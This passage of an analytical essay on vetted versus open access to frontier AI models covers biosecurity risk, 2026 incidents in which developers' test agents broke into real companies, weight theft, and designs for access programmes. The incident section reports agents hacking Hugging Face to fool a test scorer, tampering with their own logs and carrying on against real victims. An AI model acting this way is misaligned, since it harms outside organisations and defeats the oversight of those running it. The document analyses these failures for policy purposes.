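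An escaped virus can kill as many people as one released deliberately, but an accident is not an engineered catastrophe because nobody intends it. Comparisons of broad and restricted access should therefore count accidents separately. The Sverdlovsk outbreak stayed local because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. If an influenza virus modified to spread more easily escaped, the outbreak could reach much farther.

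*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an estimate that accidents in American research on potential pandemic viruses have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year. If the United States does a quarter of this research, as the paper assumes, the worldwide chance is 0.008 to 0.4 per cent a year. In the original estimate, deliberate misuse of the research is about as serious a risk as accidents, so including it doubles the total.

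If approved researchers used AI to do twice as much of this work with the same precautions, the yearly risk of an accidental pandemic would rise by 0.008 to 0.4 percentage points. In the calculation from Righetti's figures, giving AI help only to biology PhDs added 0.12 points of risk from deliberate misuse. The added risk from accidents could therefore be anywhere from much smaller than the added risk from misuse to about three times as large. A developer that approves a virology laboratory should ask about its safety record as well as its intentions.

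### Developers' models that broke into other organisations

AI developers are trusted institutions too. In 2026 four of them disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Developer | Whose systems its models entered | How the developer found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at another service | A security alert, about a week after the attack | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in |
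| Anthropic | Three organisations, with a fourth incident reported later | A search of old test records | 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Its testing company told developers in late July | 5 August, the day a news site reported it |
| Google | Three companies | The same testing company told developers in late July | September, after a newspaper reported it |

OpenAI's case was the most serious. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 passwords and other secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

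METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

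OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty let the test continue. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

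OpenAI says the agents took limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customers. The company delayed training runs and locked away the research model. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, the models had internet access, although their instructions stated that they did not. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Another model stopped when it realised this. Neither of the two victims that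 Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. A summary in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), lists a temporary halt in training among the consequences.

Reuters reporters Pardesi, Sultan and Dey attribute Meta's case to the same mistake at Irregular, and relay a report by The Information that the model altered the company's internal systems. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google's models entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once they identified the companies as real.

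Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that the UK government's AI Security Institute also saw OpenAI and Anthropic models behave deceptively and take harmful actions during its tests.

The problem recurred after Irregular's mistake was corrected. In October 2026 another company, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website and posed as its staff. Trajectory Labs said they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its ordinary safeguards switched on, though Epoch AI has not confirmed the model. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its own models did in testing. If Trajectory Labs is right, other developers cannot assume the same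 of their safeguards.

### What the break-ins say about catastrophe

Nobody in these cases wanted to harm the victims. The models were attempting to pass a test, and they reached companies that had a matching name, a weak password or something else that seemed useful for passing it. The break-ins therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone at a developer would deliberately attack a power grid, but much more about accidents and how well developers can see what their models are doing. A company that needs a week to notice hundreds of its agents attacking someone else might need just as long to notice that an employee had ordered the attack.

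The accidents could get worse. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Dario Amodei's warning from September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nothing recorded so far comes close. Amodei assumes a more capable swarm, and he runs a company that competes with OpenAI, but the models have improved so quickly that his forecast is hard to dismiss.

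Only part of this risk can fairly be blamed on restricted access. Developers test their models whatever they later decide about release, and a public model lets many more people deploy an agent carelessly. But keeping a model inside the company, the strictest level of access, did not protect Hugging Face.

### Stolen weights and borrowed accounts

Restriction also fails if someone steals the model's weights. Attackers who obtain them gain as much as they would from an open release, but defenders are worse off than they would be under one because they don't get access.

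There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights from its developer. The known leaks came from people who had permission to hold the weights. Llama's weights leaked this way in 2023. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, put one of Mistral's older models online, as the company's chief executive confirmed. These leaks are a good reason for a developer to host a restricted model itself rather than give copies to partners.

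RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and described five levels of security. The first should withstand amateurs, and the fifth should withstand most operations by the most capable states. RAND advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and plan for malicious employees. It also warned that protection against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Until a developer has made that investment, one or two foreign intelligence services may also have access to a model it restricts to approved users.

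Borrowing an account is easier than stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release, but unapproved users got into it on the day the company announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg reported, according to Fortune (2026), that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and that it still had access when the news broke later that month. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

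Criminals also trade in accounts for ordinary models. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, reports discounts of up to 97 per cent, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account. These accounts mostly give access to public versions, whose safeguards still apply. A stolen account in a vetted programme would be worth more, because the developer has removed some of the safeguards. If each of 200 approved organisations had a 1 per cent chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose control is about 87 per cent. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen account can be shut off once the developer notices the theft.

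Distillation copies a model from its answers, so it needs neither the model's weights nor special access. Three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* reports that Anthropic alleges operators linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. Alibaba denies the allegation. That would be about 27 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so a developer that checked accounts one at a time could easily miss the copying.

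### A small group with sole use of the best models

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that an institution can also keep its models secure and use them to take power. People who seize a state have always needed others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and coups have failed because those people refused. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

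The paper describes three routes. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helps to build. Or a few people could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking. Restricted access makes the third route more likely. The leaders of a company could run a huge number of copies of a model that outsiders had never seen, while courts, journalists and rival companies had no comparable model.

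A coup could lead to an engineered catastrophe even if it did not involve one. The plotters might shut down vital systems to take control, and a government that nobody could remove could more easily hide a programme like the Soviet one.

Nobody has tried this, and the argument depends on models more capable and independent than today's. Competition also makes it less likely, since several developers sell models of similar strength and open-weight models follow within months, at least in cybersecurity. Davidson and colleagues reply that if AI automates AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. That is plausible, but the danger then depends on how fast progress becomes, which nobody can predict with confidence.

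Open weights are one possible remedy. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, and that other ways of avoiding dependence on a few companies are "fewer and harder". The post stays neutral on open weights overall and doubts that they can last. Open weights are an incomplete remedy because publishing a model does not give others the computers to run it. A company with a hundred times as many chips as its critics can run about a hundred times as many copies. Publishing last year's model also does not reveal what a developer is running internally this year.

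A milder concentration of power already exists, because a few companies choose which defenders are well equipped. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm without access may lose customers to a firm that has it, even if the first firm protects customers better. The developer also sells to the organisations it vets, which gives it a reason to favour large customers.

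Those companies' customers can also lose a model suddenly, as happened when a US export-control order restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the government lifted it on 30 June. If most of a country's utilities defended themselves with the same one or two models, a single decision or outage could weaken them all at once.

### Stronger oversight without public release

A developer could let outsiders check its conduct without a public release by giving the same model to several independent bodies, so that none has sole use of it. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing of this kind.

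The Hugging Face case supports this reply. METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. If OpenAI had simply sold its research model to the public, outsiders could have used it but would not have seen the records of what it had done inside the company. Access to an institution's records is more useful than access to its products for finding out how the institution behaves.

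But this kind of oversight is only as strong as the institution allows or the law requires. OpenAI invited the reviewers and limited their review to 7–13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. Irregular's mistake also affected three developers at once, so relying on a single outside tester can spread failures as well as catch them.

A first test of whether an institution deserves trust is whether one person could misuse the model alone. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would do so. If 500 employees can each switch off the safeguards, the chance that at least one of them would misuse the model is about 39 per cent. If a second person has to approve and the two are independent, both would be willing to misuse it in only about one pair in a million. The real figure would be higher, because conspirators look for each other and managers can pressure their staff, so the second person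 should not report to the first.

It also matters who reads the logs, and how soon. OpenAI had an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and some of Anthropic's transcripts sat for about three months before anyone found the break-ins. METR and Redwood Research also found that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. An institution should therefore store its logs where neither the staff nor the models under observation can change them.

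The value of an outside audit also depends on who chooses the auditors and what they may see. An auditor who can pick the dates, interview staff and publish without permission provides much better evidence than one who receives a selection of files. Sverdlovsk is the extreme example of restricted access, because independent scientists could not investigate there until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

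An institution's record of disclosing its own failures is harder to judge. Anthropic published its cases within a week of finding them. Google told the three companies but not the public, because it believed the safeguards had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It is good that Google's models stopped, but they had already entered three companies' systems, and other organisations could have learned from that. An institution that reports no failures may have had none, or it may never have looked. It helps to know how many test runs or accounts it searched, over what period, and whether anyone outside repeated the search.

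## Designing vetted access and deciding when to widen it

Vetted access is a compromise between selling a model to everyone and reserving it for a few partners. Most of the examples in this section come from cybersecurity, because OpenAI publishes detailed rules for its programme there and has revised them repeatedly in 2026.

### From application to expulsion

A vetted access programme starts with deciding which capability to restrict. This is hard in cybersecurity because the wording of a request often reveals little about its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a pilot in February, gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone repairing software or someone planning to break into it. OpenAI therefore kept its general models open to everyone, with safeguards, and offered fewer refusals to people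 who verified their identity.

The developer then sets tiers of access. OpenAI added some in April, and in May its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed what each tier allowed. When a user asked for an attack on a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites, the public version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help detect the flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the attack but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, wrote a program to attack a live website and tested it on a practice server. In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into a lower tier, Blue, and a higher tier, Red.

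The next step is to check identity and purpose. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals show a government ID and go through the kind of customer checks banks use, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the state of their device. Purpose is much harder to verify than identity, because an attacker can describe defensive work as well as anyone. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

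Approved users then meet fewer refusals, but the reduction depends heavily on their tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them. With Blue approval the same model completed 2.0 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red approval, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue approval therefore makes almost no difference for this kind of work, and access to it depends mainly on the check for Red.

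The test measures whether the model will answer, not whether its answers work, and it leaves out simpler tasks, where the lower tier unlocks more. The React example suggests that an attacker who got into that tier could obtain a working attack on a published flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

A tier can also become more permissive without admitting anyone new. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed only 57.3 per cent of the same requests, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. A developer that tracks only the number of approved users would miss this change in risk.

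Approval does not loosen any safeguards until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, where Daybreak is off by default, each user must also turn it on. This seems sensible, because an AI agent doing ordinary work keeps its ordinary safeguards.

The developer also has to monitor what approved users do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit access to permissive models for customers whose data it does not keep, or who reach the model through a third-party platform, because it has less information about who they are and what they intend to do. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, OpenAI accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. Customers with a no-retention agreement must set up an additional safety process.

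The last step is suspension or expulsion. OpenAI's terms for organisations, printed in English on its Albanian-language page *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, require customers to report suspected misuse immediately. They let OpenAI suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A customer that breaks the terms must also cover the uncapped costs of any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI. This liability gives a large company a strong reason to watch its own staff, but it won't deter an attacker who used a false name.

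### The programmes in December 2026

| Programme | Who can get in | What approval unlocks | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations that pass checks | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, but normally not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 | Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
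| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations in April, and about 150 more from June | Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software | New partners must first meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that apply and pass a check | The model behind the public Fable 5.2, with fewer blocks | Separate routes for cybersecurity and life sciences |

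OpenAI's Daybreak covers only cybersecurity, and a separate restricted model, GPT-Rosalind, covers life sciences. This separation is useful because a good record in network defence is no evidence that someone should get help with virology. Anthropic achieves a similar separation with two access routes to the same model.

OpenAI requires a higher level of approval for reduced refusals on its stronger models. Someone with only Blue approval gets fewer refusals of security requests from GPT-6 Sol, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. A Blue approval therefore loses value with each new generation unless OpenAI extends it. In its rules of about 20 November, OpenAI reserved reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra for Red customers. By the end of the month, it had extended them to Blue users inside organisations with Red approval. This is a cautious way to widen access, because OpenAI has already vetted the new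 users' employers and can hold them responsible.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use different criteria to choose who gets access. In April, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios, and OpenAI said it wanted clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly automate. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their code would do. OpenAI's approach can admit thousands of trustworthy people who have little to protect, while Anthropic's leaves out thousands of defenders whose systems matter less individually but are important collectively. The difference has since narrowed, because Red is also selective and anyone can buy Fable 5.2.

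### Three designs on paper

The differential access proposal of June 2025, written for cybersecurity, combines both grounds by rating defenders on how securely they could use a strong model and how much other people depend on them. The developer also rates the model, then promotes weak models to everyone, manages access to stronger ones, and denies access to the most dangerous by default. Under the proposal, some defenders should still get even the most dangerous capabilities. It treats failing to equip defenders as a mistake in its own right, whereas most safety policies address only what attackers might gain.

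It also suggests a way to help organisations that could not use a dangerous model safely. The model's owner runs simulated attacks for them, so a small hospital gets a list of its weaknesses without getting access to the model. This limits the number of people with access, but somebody at the hospital still has to fix the weaknesses.

Özcan and colleagues, writing about open weights, want developers to open a model only as far as they can demonstrate is safe. They suggest letting approved researchers download models that are too risky to publish but useful to science, similar to the controlled access that UK Biobank gives to medical data. They also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers can experiment with a model without getting its weights. They concede that some future models might be too dangerous for any level of openness.

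The sandbox is the better of these two ideas for a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, because controlled downloads can quickly turn into open weights, as the Llama leak showed. A sandbox would limit researchers who need to study the weights directly, but they could visit a secure laboratory.

The most recent design comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They divide AI systems into tiers for learning, for exploration, and for work at the frontier. The first tier is open to anonymous users, the second asks for identification as capability rises, and the third admits only vetted organisations. They score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability ($T_C$), its autonomy ($T_A$), the consequences of failure in its field ($T_D$), and its intended use and safety record ($T_S$). The highest score decides the tier:

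$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$

Taking the maximum stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous capability with safer scores elsewhere. Including autonomy also makes sense, because the agents' freedom to act unsupervised mattered as much as their skill in the Hugging Face break-in. But the rule classifies whole systems. A model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would go in the top tier, so a student who wanted help with an essay would have to use a weaker model or belong to a vetted organisation. Current programmes restrict particular requests and leave the model on public sale for everything else. Toh and Jain's approach would be safer if filters often fail, but it would burden ordinary users far more if filters mostly work.

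The three designs also disagree about open weights. The differential access proposal allows developers to publish a model when equally capable open ones already exist. Toh and Jain would never allow public downloads of frontier models, whatever others had released. Özcan and colleagues would base the decision on evidence of safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Toh and Jain also want regulatory bodies to assign the tiers, while the differential access proposal leaves most choices to developers. None of the three gives a numerical threshold above which a model is too capable for its current level of access.

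### A maintainer with no employer

Suppose a woman works alone and unpaid to maintain a small file-compression program that runs on hundreds of millions of devices. She has no employer and has never published security research. She wants a strong model to search her code for flaws and test whether they are serious.

OpenAI would let her apply for Daybreak Blue. She would need to be at least 18, live in a region where the programme operates, pay for an eligible plan and set up stronger account security, which includes buying a physical sign-in key that nobody can copy remotely. She would then have to pass an identity check, and OpenAI would also consider her intended use and her ability to strengthen security more widely. If she succeeded, GPT-6 Sol would refuse fewer of her requests. She could not apply for Red, so she could not get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra.

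OpenAI also offers selected maintainers of important projects credits and conditional access to its code-scanning tool. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites open-source maintainers to request subsidised access, but applying doesn't guarantee them money or access to a model. The subsidy could matter to maintainers who earn nothing from their software.

She would have more trouble at Anthropic, because Mythos 5.2 is for organisations, as was the June expansion of Glasswing. Her program might well be important enough, and Anthropic planned to prioritise maintainers of critical open-source software in later rounds. A non-profit foundation that supported her project could perhaps apply for her. Otherwise she could use the public Fable 5.2, whose filters block exploit code, or wait for Anthropic to scan her program and send a report.

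Each programme can make two mistakes with her application. It can refuse a real defender, in which case flaws may remain in software that hundreds of millions of people use. Or it can admit an attacker who claims to be a maintainer. Let $q$ be the chance that an applicant is an attacker, $B$ the benefit of admitting a defender and $H$ the harm of admitting an attacker. Admission does more good than harm on average if $(1-q)B$ is greater than $qH$, which means

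$q < \frac{B}{B+H}$

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 200 applicants with this applicant's profile is an attacker, and that admitting an attacker to the lower tier does 500 times as much harm as admitting a defender does good. The programme should then refuse anyone whose probability of being an attacker is above about 0.2 per cent. Hers is 0.5 per cent, so it should refuse her unless it learns something that brings the probability below that cut-off.

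It could ask her to sign a message with the digital key she uses to release new versions, which would show that she controls the project. If 90 per cent of real maintainers can do this and only 5 per cent of attackers can, passing lowers the chance that she is an attacker to about 0.03 per cent. That is well below the cut-off, so this ten-minute check changes the decision from refusal to approval. She would still be refused the higher tier, where an attacker might do 10,000 times as much harm as a defender does good and the cut-off is therefore 0.01 per cent. The main argument for having tiers is that the same person can qualify for one and not the other.

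The 5 per cent allows for attackers who really maintain software. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. After more than two years of useful work he had become a maintainer, and in early 2024 added a backdoor into computers that used the program. A Microsoft engineer noticed that logins had become slightly slower and found the backdoor before it spread widely. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

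Jia Tan could have passed any test of whether he controlled the project. A government ID check might have stopped him, but if a state backed him, it might have supplied a genuine document in a false name. No check on an applicant's past will catch everybody, so the access programme also has to watch what people do after approval. Even a maintainer with a perfect record should attract attention if she keeps asking for attacks on other people's software or uses the model more than her own small project could require.

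If OpenAI refused our maintainer by mistake, she might never learn why. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant describes being turned down after passing the outside identity check. Support replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. By November, OpenAI was offering some applicants a second attempt.

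OpenAI has good reason to keep the details of its checks secret, since explaining a refusal would show attackers what to change. But a second person could review a refusal without revealing anything about the checks. That review would be worth the staff time when the applicant maintains widely used software, because the benefit of admitting her is unusually large.

### How much time early access buys

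Giving defenders a model first helps only if their fixes reach users before attackers get an equally good model. The time left for searching is

$S = L - V - P - I$

where $L$ is the open-weight lag, $V$ the time taken to vet defenders and set them up, $P$ the time to write a patch and $I$ the time users take to install it. If $S$ is zero or negative, fixes arrive too late for the typical user even if defenders find flaws on their first day.

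The lag in cybersecurity has been roughly 122 to 213 days, and a patch typically takes about 14 days to write and 43 to install. If vetting takes 30 days, defenders have 35 days to find flaws they can still patch in time with the shorter lag, and 126 with the longer one. With the shorter lag, each extra week of vetting uses up a fifth of that search time, so a slow application process is a security problem.

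Project Glasswing shows how little time partners can have before an open-weight model catches up. The second group of partners, which included those running power and water systems, joined about two months after the first. If an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview four months after its April announcement, the second group would have had about nine weeks, barely enough to write and install a single patch. In fact, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity had apparently still not matched Mythos Preview in October, so these partners had longer than Anthropic could have counted on.

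The calculation uses median times, so half of organisations take longer to install patches than it assumes. Attackers also don't have to wait for open weights if they can steal an approved account. But the lag matters less for defenders who use the model to detect intruders, because they benefit from the first day. A developer with limited places should probably approve software makers before organisations that only install their updates, except for organisations with control systems that nobody else can repair.

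Starting vetting earlier would help more than making it faster. A developer usually knows weeks before release that a model is unusually good at hacking. If the developer keeps a list of approved defenders ready, $V$ is close to zero for them when a new model arrives. This is perhaps the best reason to run a vetting programme even when current models don't seem to require one.

### When to widen, hold or withdraw

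On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for Mythos-level cyber capabilities to go on general sale. It put Fable 5 on general sale later that month. The release can be consistent with the statement, because Anthropic had said that safeguards need to be both strong and precise, and Fable's filters gain strength by giving up precision and blocking a lot of legitimate work. But there was no published test that outsiders could use to check whether the safeguards had become good enough. A developer that says in advance what would justify wider access will find it harder to widen access for commercial reasons alone.

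The signals in this table are a judgement about what to look for, since the industry has no agreed standard.

| Evidence | Widen | Hold | Tighten or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attempts to defeat the safeguards | Skilled testers fail after an agreed number of hours | Testers succeed, but the developer can repair the weakness | Testers or criminals succeed in a way the developer cannot repair |
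| Repairs | Most users have installed fixes for the serious flaws that defenders found | Unfixed reports are piling up | Attackers are using findings that leaked from the programme |
| Conduct of approved users | Very little misuse, and the developer can see most use | The developer sees too little use to judge | Approved users have caused serious harm |
| Open-weight models | One matches the gated capability | The best are months behind | No reason to tighten |

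An open-weight model is a reason to widen access only if it matches the restricted capability itself. In biology, the second row would cover defences such as DNA screening and respirator stockpiles.

The third row is easy to misread, because a small pilot that finds no misuse is only weak evidence that misuse is rare. If a share $p$ of users would misuse the model, the chance that a pilot with $n$ users finds no misuse is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if a pilot with 500 users finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 300 people in a programme with 50,000 users. If monitoring catches only half of all misuse, those figures double to 1.2 per cent and 600 people.

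Pilot users are usually the most trustworthy applicants, so later ones may behave worse. A developer should therefore widen access in steps, perhaps tripling the number of users each time, and study a few weeks of records before the next step. In cybersecurity, the time open-weight models take to catch up limits how long this can take. Five three-week steps would bring the number of users from 500 to about 120,000 in less than four months.

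When something goes wrong, the developer should make the smallest change that stops it. If one account is stolen, the developer should suspend it, but a fault in the identity check affects everyone who passed through it. In 2026 OpenAI found a technical fault of this kind in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individuals, apologised and asked them to apply again. That probably interrupted the work of honest defenders, but the rest of the programme kept running. Defenders should keep a second model ready, since they can lose access suddenly for reasons unrelated to them, as happened under the US order affecting Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

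A developer can't take any of these steps with open weights. Suppose a model causes harm at a steady rate of $h$ a year, and its developer discovers this three months after release. If the developer had hosted the model, it could withdraw it and limit the harm to about $0.25h$. If it had published the weights, the release would keep adding harm until somebody else published an equivalent model. If that took two years, the total would be $2h$, eight times as much as with hosting. If it took four months, the total would be about $0.33h$, only slightly more than with hosting.

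Being unable to reverse a release therefore matters most when nobody else is about to release the same capability. The developer has to decide before it knows how long others will take to release it, so it should lean towards waiting when it is clearly ahead.

### How programmes fail

A developer can detect most failures of a vetting programme from records it already has, or could easily collect.

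| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| False refusals | Approved defenders report blocked requests, give up, or move to open-weight models |
| Shared or stolen accounts | One account is active in distant places at once, or around the clock, or on unrelated projects |
| Use that nobody logs | Much of the traffic comes through resellers or from customers with no-retention agreements |
| Favour to large firms and allied countries | Small or foreign applicants wait longer and get refused more often than similar large or domestic ones |
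| Too few staff | The queue grows, or reviewers approve nearly everyone in a few minutes |

False refusals are the most visible of these. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Complaints alone are a poor measure, because people who never applied don't complain and attackers may complain loudly. It would be better to collect several hundred requests from real defensive work, run them through each tier every month and publish the share that the safeguards block. OpenAI's own test of completed requests mostly covers aggressive techniques, so it does not show how often a hospital's security team gets refused.

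Physical security keys make stolen passwords nearly useless, and OpenAI withdraws approval from individuals who stop using one. But an approved user can lend the key to a friend or type requests for them. Sharing within a company is even harder to notice, because dozens of employees may legitimately use one project. The developer can limit the damage by tying approval to named people and a described project, and it can then compare their requests with that description.

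Unlogged use becomes a bigger problem when vetted companies build the model into their own services. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI started a partner programme in June that lets security companies do this for their customers. The programme is a good way to reach a small water company that would never apply by itself. But the security company deals with the customer, and OpenAI may see only requests from an approved partner. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak rules forbid passing access to customers, so the partner programme is an exception that needs its own controls. At a minimum, partners should keep logs that OpenAI can inspect after an incident and verify that each customer owns the systems it wants tested.

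Favouritism can be unintentional. Daybreak does not operate in every region, Red excludes people who work alone, and an identity service will probably make more mistakes with documents it rarely handles. Glasswing's second group came from more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. Some of these limits have security reasons, since a developer can investigate an applicant more easily in a country whose authorities cooperate. But the same software runs everywhere, and an unfixed flaw in a program is just as dangerous to a power company in Ohio if the program's maintainer is a volunteer in Kenya. Publishing approval rates and waiting times by country and size of organisation would show whether the limits reflect risk or convenience.

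Several of the other failures stem from the shortage of staff. When OpenAI expanded its programme in April, it expected vetting to take time, according to Axios. If 300,000 defenders applied, in line with Anthropic's estimate of the need, spending two hours on each application would occupy about 350 reviewers for a year.

Developers are unlikely to hire that many reviewers, so most vetting will have to be automatic, as OpenAI intends. Automatic checks are quick and treat people alike, but one fault can affect many applicants, as happened at OpenAI. It therefore makes sense to automate the lower tier, where an attacker gains less, and to reserve human reviewers for the higher tier, appeals, and unusual cases like the maintainer's.

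## Who decides, and under what rules

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules for their own vetted access programmes and can change them at any time. Alternatively, the law could require developers to follow their own published policies, a government could review models before release or require a licence, or several states could agree on common limits.

The best argument for letting the developer decide is that it knows the model better than anyone and can tighten a filter within hours. But the developer also collects the revenue from a release and would bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn a company $1 billion and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected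 loss is at most $0.5 billion, and the release looks profitable to it.

Some American states have started to hold developers to their published policies. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Such laws keep officials out of technical choices they may not understand. They also let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, though a company that promises very little can easily keep its word.

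Government review adds information that a developer lacks. An intelligence agency may know which foreign groups are trying to steal a model, and a public laboratory can compare models from rivals that would not show them to each other. Licensing adds the power to refuse, which matters most for the least careful developer. However, officials are likely to refuse too often, because the public blames them for a catastrophe they allowed but hardly ever for flaws that stayed unfixed while defenders waited for a licence.

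Only an agreement between states could bind every developer. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to violate it for two decades. A ban on publishing the weights of very capable models would be easier to check, because everyone can see when a developer publishes them. States would still have to agree on which models are too capable to publish, and the ban would not help them learn about models that governments kept to themselves.

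### The executive order of June 2026

The United States has mostly chosen to review AI models without the power to block their release. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It tells several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

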